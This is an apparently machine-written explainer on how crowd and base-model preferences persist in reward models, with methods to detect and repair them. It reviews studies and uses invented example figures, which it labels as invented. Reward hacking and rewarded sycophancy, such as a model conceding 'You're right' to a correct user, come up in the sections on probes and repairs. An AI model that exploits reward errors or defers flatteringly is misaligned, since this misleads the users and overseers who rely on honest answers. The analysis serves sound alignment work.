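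The difference already existed in the language models before any preference training. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words. Christian and colleagues compared 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters. In every pairing, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma, and the gap generally grew with model size. Choosing a larger base model is therefore unlikely to avoid the problem.

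The reward models in the controlled experiment were trained from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from one collection, or on 77,000 from another. The gap was smaller with more pairs, whichever collection they came from, but it mostly closed only at around 100,000. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, during the first of two passes through the data, and the second pass changed it little.

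A possible reason, based on the span argument, is that few ordinary preference pairs contrast love with freedom while everything else is equal, so training on them may do little to change those scores. Christian and colleagues did not test this.

Training on 100,000 pairs did not close the gap for the reward models built on Qwen, which favoured communion over agency even more strongly than the Gemma ones did. This preference did not weaken during training and may have grown.

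One published reward model was trained on 632,000 pairs and then on the 77,000-pair collection, and a large gap also remained between its Llama and Gemma versions. Its developers used a regulariser that preserves the model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think the regulariser may also have preserved the base model's values, though they did not isolate its effect. If they are right, adding a language-modelling loss during preference pretraining may also preserve the base model's leanings.

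The figure of 100,000 pairs depends on how Christian and colleagues trained. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the lowest rate suggested earlier for the organisation's trials. More aggressive training might close the gap with fewer pairs. They also tracked only two kinds of value in their training runs. They relied on one-word answers, although earlier work had found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers.

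More importantly, these are the base model's leanings, and a crowd's may last for a longer or shorter time. A new reward model's output layer starts with random weights, so the base model's leanings can affect scores only through the features. After preference pretraining, the crowd's preference for deference is in the output layer as well as the features. It may therefore be stronger when target fine-tuning starts, but it may also be easier to reverse, because pairs that contrast blunt and deferential answers target it directly. In the earlier two-feature example, 200 such labels were enough to reverse it, but that example assumed ideal features, so a real model could need far more.

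### Rankings that new preference data did not correct

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of earlier preference data. It compares two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, both built on the same 435-million-parameter base model. The first was trained on three preference datasets covering web-based answers, summaries and instruction following. The second was trained on those three plus 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF.

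The first model agreed with 57% of the HH-RLHF labels and the second with 74%. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance". Sorting the pairs by what each model did gives:

| First model | Second model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

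The last column comes from GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled each response as helpful or harmless. The column leaves out the many pairs for which GPT-4 Turbo reported no difference.

Much of the 18% that stayed wrong probably reflects chance overlap or bad labels rather than a residual prior. If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would still be wrong on about 11% of pairs (0.43 × 0.26). Bad labels could account for much of the rest, because when a label contradicts the quality of the responses, any sensible model will appear to get the pair wrong. GPT-4's judgment matched the human label on only a third of these pairs. It also found no difference between the two responses in 73% of the whole dataset, and Revel and colleagues often could not tell the responses apart when they read pairs. They add that the two models and GPT-4 may share a standard of helpfulness that differs from the annotators',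 which would be a real bias. The data cannot separate these explanations.

Changes in what the models reward are more informative. Revel and colleagues estimated how much each of 19 features added to a response's score, compared with other responses to the same prompt. Before fine-tuning, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85; afterward, it raised the score by 2.09. Eloquence still raised the score after fine-tuning, but by 0.81 instead of 1.40. New preference data can therefore reverse an earlier preference, at least for a quality the data were collected to teach, while only weakening another. The remaining preference for eloquence may not come from the earlier datasets, though, because the HH-RLHF annotators may also have liked eloquent answers.

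Tone also affected the second model's rankings. Its agreement with the human labels fell by 3 points after another language model rewrote a sample of responses without changing their meaning. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the rewriting made the preferred response less positive. The model could likewise score a blunt answer lower.

This comparison differs considerably from the organisation's situation. The second model trained on all four datasets, so the experiment does not show what happens when the new preferences come last. The added dataset was also a large crowd dataset, whereas the organisation has a thousand pairs from one principal. HH-RLHF was part of the second model's training data, so the 26% measures how poorly the model fitted labels it had already seen and is weak evidence of how it would judge new questions.

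### Memorised exceptions

A reward model can also fit a principal's labels without changing how it judges new responses. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how often this happens on PRISM and on English conversations from Community Alignment. For each pair, they calculated

memorisation = (average probability of the recorded choice when the pair is in the training data) − (the same average when it is held out).

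Suppose a model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.4 when trained without it. Memorisation is the difference, 0.5, and the model would rank the pair wrongly without that training.

To estimate both averages, they trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They kept all of a person's pairs together, so the held-out pairs always came from people whose labels the model had not seen. They then tested which features of the responses predicted memorisation.

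The models relied on length and compliance when judging unseen pairs, so they usually predicted the person's choice correctly if it was the longer, more complex or more compliant response. When the person had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models tended to get it right only after training on that pair. In PRISM, the preferred response in the most heavily memorised pairs was often brief, sometimes a single word.

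An organisation that wants short answers and sometimes needs the model to tell a technician no could therefore see excellent training accuracy on its 1,000 pairs while the model still favours long, compliant answers to new questions. The organisation has one advantage, because short answers were exceptions in PRISM and memorising them was an easy way to reduce the loss. If nearly all of the organisation's labels favour the blunter answer, a general rule against padding fits the data better than a thousand separate exceptions.

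Some of the memorisation had little to do with the quality of the responses. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour the styles of particular ones. In Community Alignment, the reward models memorised the choices of less educated participants. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to a second round of recruitment, because these participants did not differ from the others in their English or their topics. An organisation could create a similar shortcut by having one language model write all its blunt answers and another write all its deferential ones. The reward model could then learn to score answers by which model wrote them instead of by how blunt they are.

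The models also memorised the pairs in which people had expressed the strongest preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, since a model should be able to predict clear preferences from general rules and save memorisation for the difficult cases. The Bradley–Terry loss may encourage this memorisation, because widening a score gap lowers the loss even when the gap already has the right sign.

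Deference was less of a problem than length. The features that measured sycophancy had little effect overall. The models did worse on unseen pairs in which only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question, and on these they underestimated how much people liked deference. The residual prior in an organisation's reward model may therefore not favour deference, even though the crowd does.

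These are associations, and the design may exaggerate memorisation in two ways. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes, although validation results were best after one, and extra passes give a model more chances to memorise. Some held-out errors may also reflect real differences between people, which no model could predict without labels from the person concerned. A smaller check with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with slightly more memorisation and little improvement on unseen pairs.

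The study had no preference pretraining stage either, so the reliance on length came from the training data or the base model. A crowd-trained reward model that already favours long answers could be even more likely to treat a principal's short ones as exceptions, but no experiment has measured this.

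## Testing for remaining crowd preferences and acting on the result

The organisation can check for remaining crowd preferences by repeating the training with one component changed, and by probing the finished reward model. Repeating the training comes first because only it can show whether general preference pretraining caused a problem.

### Three versions of the first stage

The comparison needs three reward models that start from the same base model and finish with the same fine-tuning on the same target pairs. The first has no preference pretraining, the second trains first on the general preference pairs, and the third trains first on those same pairs with shuffled labels, where a coin flip decides which response in each pair counts as preferred.

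The model with shuffled labels is trained on the same text for the same number of updates as the model with real labels, but it learns nothing about what the crowd liked. If it does better than the model without pretraining, the gain comes from the text or the extra training. If the model with real labels does better still, the further gain comes from the crowd's judgements. Those judgements reflect both competence and values, since voters reward correct answers as well as deferential ones. A fourth version, with labels shuffled only on pairs whose responses differ in deference, can partly separate the two.

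The shuffled version should make a single pass over the data, because with more passes the model would start to memorise the random labels. Afterwards it should predict held-out crowd votes correctly about half the time. If it does clearly better, some real labels remained in the data. Random labels also push all score differences towards zero, which may damage the model's features. If the shuffled version does much worse than no pretraining, comparing it with the version trained on real labels will exaggerate how useful the crowd's judgements are.

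One run of each version is not enough. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, and trained five reward models from each copy. For the largest T5 they used, the 25 reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. An organisation can't repeat the pretraining of its base model, but it can vary the seeds of both the general stage and target fine-tuning.

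With three seeds for each stage and target sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs, each version takes 27 fine-tuning runs. (The version without a general stage uses nine fine-tuning seeds instead.) If each run makes four passes over its target set, all 81 runs together process about 190,000 pairs. One general run processes 800,000, so the general runs take most of the compute.

The following averages are invented. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on pairs where the crowd and the organisation agree, and the second is accuracy on contested pairs.

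| Target pairs | No preference pretraining | General preferences | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 62% / 58% | 78% / 10% | 60% / 57% |
| 500 | 67% / 64% | 79% / 15% | 66% / 63% |
| 1,000 | 72% / 70% | 80% / 20% | 71% / 69% |

Pretraining on shuffled labels does about as well as no pretraining, so the crowd's judgements explain both the gain on agreed pairs and the loss on contested ones. Each doubling of the target data recovers only 5 points on contested pairs. At that rate, the model would need about 64,000 target pairs to reach even 50%, so labelling more pairs of the same kind is not a practical fix.

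### A higher average with the distinctive values lost

Suppose the bottom row comes from a test set of 950 agreed pairs and 50 contested ones. The model with general preferences gets 760 of the agreed pairs and 10 of the contested pairs right, or 77.0% overall. The model without them gets 684 and 35 right, or 71.9%. The model with general preferences therefore scores higher overall, even though it matches the crowd's preference on four out of five contested pairs.

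The total also depends on the share of contested pairs in the test set. General preferences add 8 points on agreed pairs and subtract 50 on contested ones, so they raise the total as long as contested pairs make up less than 8/58 of the test set, or about 14%. Two testers who sampled different questions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two models.

Fifty pairs are few, but enough for a difference this large. The 95% interval is 11% to 33% for the model with general preferences and 56% to 81% for the model without. Comparing the models pair by pair is more precise, because both judged the same 50 pairs. Suppose the results overlap like this:

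| | Right without general preferences | Wrong without general preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Right with general preferences | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong with general preferences | 27 | 13 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 29 pairs on which one model was right and the other wrong, because the other pairs don't distinguish the models. If the models were equally good, those 29 pairs would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 27 to 2 would occur about once in 600,000 tries. The estimated loss is 50 points, with a 95% interval of about 34 to 66.

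A test on the same 50 pairs could easily miss a smaller loss. If one model got 25 right and the other 20, and they differed on 15 pairs, the split would be 10 to 5. Chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. Detecting a true 10-point loss reliably would take around 230 contested pairs, assuming the models differ on a similar share of them. The test also compares only two particular models, so the organisation should repeat it with models trained from different seeds to check that the loss recurs.

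Crowd votes and staff relabelling should first confirm that the pairs are contested. Otherwise, a general model's ordinary mistakes could look like a clash of values.

### Swapping the crowd

To measure how strongly a crowd's preferences persist after fine-tuning, the organisation can pretrain two reward models on crowds that disagree, then fine-tune both identically. Any consistent difference between the finished models must come from the crowds.

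Ideally, the two crowds should have judged the same responses, because otherwise the models will also differ in the text they were trained on. Comparing countries within Community Alignment could partly meet this need, though the dataset is small for general preference pretraining. An easier option is to create an artificial second crowd by reversing the labels on general pairs in which one response is clearly more deferential and neither is more correct.

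The raw scores of two reward models may have different scales, so it is safer to compare probabilities. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two models give to the more deferential response in a test pair. Then

share remaining = (average p₁ − p₂ after fine-tuning) / (average p₁ − p₂ before fine-tuning).

Suppose the two models' averages are 0.70 and 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.45 and 0.33 afterwards. The difference has fallen from 0.30 to 0.12, so 40% of it remains. Both models now favour the blunter response on average, and their accuracy could be nearly the same, but the first still scores deference higher than the second does. Comparing two models pretrained on the same crowd with different seeds shows how large a difference chance can produce.

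The swap test cannot detect a leaning that both crowds share. If both like long answers, the finished models may both favour length and show no difference. Christian and colleagues ran the reverse test, training different base models on identical preferences, and their design likewise cannot detect anything the base models have in common.

### Changing one feature at a time

Repeated training shows that some crowd preferences remain, and probes of the finished model can help identify them. The most direct probe is an edited pair, two versions of an answer that differ in a single feature. If the organisation adds praise for the technician to a correct answer and changes nothing else, any change in score should come from the praise.

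Rewriting tends to change other things too, such as grammar or tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and ignored the original, so that the side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each of five features, they made 100 pairs and collected three human judgements per pair.

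They report skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. The four reward models they tested, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference data, chose the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, against 33.7% for people. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, against 20.9% for people. They chose list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often.

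Flattery shows why both measures are necessary. The reward models chose the flattering version at roughly the same rate as people did, if somewhat less often, but they often chose it on different pairs. They disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs. People preferred the flattering version about half the time, so a model that ignored their reasons completely would have disagreed on about 50%.

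General language models did worse as judges, choosing the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. So an organisation that wants blunt answers should be wary of using one as a judge in place of its staff.

The human judgements in this study came mostly from crowd workers in the United States and Britain, and a principal has to replace them with its own. If the organisation's staff always prefer the version without praise, the correct skew for deference is zero. The study also covered only single questions in English. Deference may matter more in longer conversations, where a user can push back against a correct answer and the model can give way.

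### Looking for features nobody suspected

Edited pairs test only the features that somebody thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest others. Given two answers and which one the reward model scored higher, the language model proposes specific behaviours that might explain the difference. Another step adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A behaviour passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The paper uses these results to train the language model to make better proposals.

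For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without this training and 21% for an older method with a preset list of attributes. More than half of the best explainer's proposals failed, so an organisation should treat them as suggestions to test. It must also decide for itself which behaviours are faults. A filter that removes only what seems unrelated to quality might keep "acknowledges the user's feelings", which this organisation may want to stop rewarding.

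Regression looks for leanings in ordinary answers, without any editing. Staff or a language model rate both responses in several hundred pairs on a list of features, and the organisation fits

r(A) − r(B) = β₁ · (difference in feature 1) + β₂ · (difference in feature 2) + … + error.

Revel and colleagues fitted the scores of single responses with a separate constant for each prompt, which is equivalent to regressing score differences on feature differences when every prompt has two responses. The size of a coefficient means little by itself because the scale of the scores is arbitrary, but the ratio between two coefficients is informative. If correctness has a coefficient of 1.5 and deference 0.3, one unit of deference raises the score as much as a fifth of a unit of correctness. A logistic regression of the staff's own choices on the same features gives the ratio the reward model should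 have.

The coefficients depend on which features are included. If deferential answers also tend to be longer and length is missing from the list, the coefficient for deference will include some of the effect of length. Including both features doesn't help much if they nearly always occur together. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature when the others predicted more than 80% of its variation. They also relied on GPT-4 Turbo's ratings, some of which changed when they used a different model. Like the regressions by Verhoeven and colleagues, these results show only associations, so a suspicious coefficient is a reason to test that feature with edited pairs.

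A sparse autoencoder, which needs no list, is a second network that learns to describe the reward model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* trained such networks on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, using about 32,000 features per layer. The paper used an approximate calculation to pick the 300 features likely to affect the score most, then switched them off one at a time and measured how much the score actually changed.

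One group of features responded to phrases such as "You're right" and "I stand corrected". Simply telling the user that they were right and the model was wrong raised the score a lot, which is the kind of preference the organisation is worried about. Switching off three of these features removed only part of this increase, so the autoencoder had not captured everything that rewarded giving in. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and for "I don't know".

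The search used only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, out of roughly 155,000, so it would probably miss features that matter mainly when two responses score similarly. Autoencoders on later layers were harder to interpret. A reader objected that one could find the same leanings by looking at high-scoring answers and editing them by hand. This objection seems fair for an organisation with limited time. The web-address result has a simple explanation in the training data, where another reader counted 940 pairs with a web address only in the rejected response and 199 with one only in the preferred response.

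*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model and uses GPT-4o to name each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature responds to themes of privacy, respect and responsible communication. A name that broad can obscure the distinction the organisation needs, since telling a technician plainly that they are wrong can also be respectful.

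### Testing every one-word answer

Exhaustive token search tests a reward model on every possible one-token answer, without sampling. It uses a question that asks for one word, scores every token in the model's vocabulary as the answer, and sorts the tokens by score. The organisation might ask for the most important quality in an adviser and see whether "honesty" ranks above "kindness". Christian and colleagues also compared rankings from different points in training, and the organisation could do the same before and after target fine-tuning.

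Models with different vocabularies split words differently, so comparisons between them can use only the tokens they share. Reward models with the same base model don't have this problem. Length is a more serious limit, because nobody can express the pressure-test question in a one-word answer. Search methods from jailbreak research can find high-scoring answers of up to about nine tokens, which is still much shorter than a paragraph of advice.

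A related measure compares two language models. In theory, if training with a reward turns the first model into the second, the reward for a word is proportional to log q − log p, plus a constant for the prompt, where p and q are the probabilities the first and second models give to that word. In practice, the largest ratios often belong to junk that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the ratio by the average probability:

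score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

Suppose the probability of one word rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and that of a junk token rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹. Their plain log ratios are 1.8 and 6.9, so the junk token ranks first. Their weighted scores are 0.63 and about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which puts the word first.

To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". Those words received the ten highest scores. But the measure also picks up differences unrelated to values. When the researchers compared small Llama and Gemma models, a pair of asterisks used for bold type scored lowest, below even "Love".

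The log ratio doesn't apply to a reward model directly, because a reward model outputs one number instead of probabilities for words. The organisation can use the ratio earlier, to compare possible base models, or later, to compare language models trained with different reward models.

### Selecting the best of many answers

Selecting answers by score amplifies a reward model's small preferences. Suppose correctness and deference vary independently among a language model's answers, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model gives correctness a weight of 1 and deference a weight of 0.5. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The selected answer is then on average 1.58 standard deviations more correct than the mean, as the organisation wanted, but there is also an unwanted increase in deference of 0.79 standard deviations.

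The organisation can test for this with best-of-N selection. Its language model writes 64 answers to each of a few hundred new questions, and the reward model chooses the best of the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. If the chosen answers become longer or more deferential as N grows, the reward model favours those features. Staff should also compare the chosen answers without knowing N or which reward model chose them.

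Selection pressure grows slowly with N. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper limit of log N − (N − 1)/N on how far selection can move the distribution of answers, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The limit is 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. Reinforcement learning can move the distribution further, so a leaning that looks tolerable at N = 64 may still grow during training. Selection also can't reveal a preference between kinds of answers that the language model never writes. If none of the 64 answers is blunt, the organisation should add some blunt ones.

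The choice of judge can reverse the result. Wang and colleagues used best-of-64 selection to compare 72-billion-parameter reward models fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs. Starting from WorldPM raised the Arena Hard score from 90.4 to 90.8 but lowered the length-adjusted Alpaca Eval score from 57.0 to 55.6. Neither judge represents the organisation, so these scores can't replace the staff's comparison.

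Averaging several reward models partly cancels their individual errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles gave better results than single reward models, but language models still exploited errors that all the members shared. For example, language models trained to write factual summaries still made them too short. A preference that every member learned from the same crowd is also a shared error.

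### Choosing a repair

If contested accuracy is low and the probes point to one feature, the first thing to try is adding contested pairs that vary that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a repair of this kind. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on the result. On average over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The changes for each feature, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

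| Feature | Edited pairs added | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| List formatting | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Flattery | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

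Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved on both measures. For list formatting and flattery, the models were no more biased than people before the repair, so it seems to have overcorrected. An organisation that dislikes flattery might welcome that, since it wants to match its own staff's preference rather than the crowd workers'. But the interval for flattery includes no change, and flattery had the fewest added pairs.

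One repair can address several features. A combined repair, using 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, reduced the skew for length from 60.1% to 45.2% and for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human figure. However, GPT-4o made both the training and test edits, so part of the improvement may come from the reward model learning GPT-4o's phrasing. The organisation should have a person or a different language model write the test edits.

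The added pairs could probably be more efficient. In each one, the preferred response was already the better answer before flattery was added to the other. In the two-feature model, the difference is (+1, −1) for quality and deference, so an update raises the weight on quality as much as it lowers the weight on deference. Once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, it learns almost nothing more from it. A pair made from one answer with and without the flattery has a difference of (0, −1), so the whole update lowers the weight on deference. Staff should confirm that they prefer the plain version.

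He and colleagues repair reward models in much the same way, but use the behaviours their explainer found. They also check that the preferred response is still better after the edit. They report better results on tests of reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors) and little loss of general accuracy.

Changing the source makes more sense if the swap test shows that much of the difference between crowds remains, or if many unrelated features are wrong at once. If the version with partly shuffled labels keeps the 80% accuracy on agreed pairs and brings accuracy on contested pairs back up, the organisation can remove the general pairs that differ in deference and keep the rest, without searching for a new crowd. If it doesn't, the next candidate is a crowd with different habits, such as the engineering forum in the earlier example.

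When the model without preference pretraining shows the same leaning, the leaning did not come from the crowd, and a new crowd may not help. Contested pairs are still worth trying because they take little effort. But the leanings that Christian and colleagues traced to the base model persisted after training on tens of thousands of ordinary pairs, so changing the base model may be easier when the leaning is broad. The organisation can shortlist candidates with the log ratio, train a reward model from each on the same small set of pairs, and compare the reward models on edited pairs. It then has to compare training with and without general preferences again on the new base model, since a stronger one may need them less.

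As when choosing a source, the final test needs contested pairs that played no part in choosing the repair.

The last option is to drop the general stage. This is an easy decision if general preferences no longer improve accuracy on agreed pairs at the principal's full number of labels, or if shuffled labels do just as well. It is harder if the general stage still helps on agreed pairs but the loss on contested pairs remains after every repair. In the example with 1,000 test pairs, general preferences prevent 76 errors on agreed pairs and cause 25 on contested ones, so they are worth keeping only if an error on a contested pair is less than about three times (76/25) as bad as an error on an agreed pair. If wrongly approving a skipped pressure test is ten times as bad as choosing the weaker of two answers about lubricants, the organisation should use the model trained without general preferences,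 even though its average accuracy is lower.
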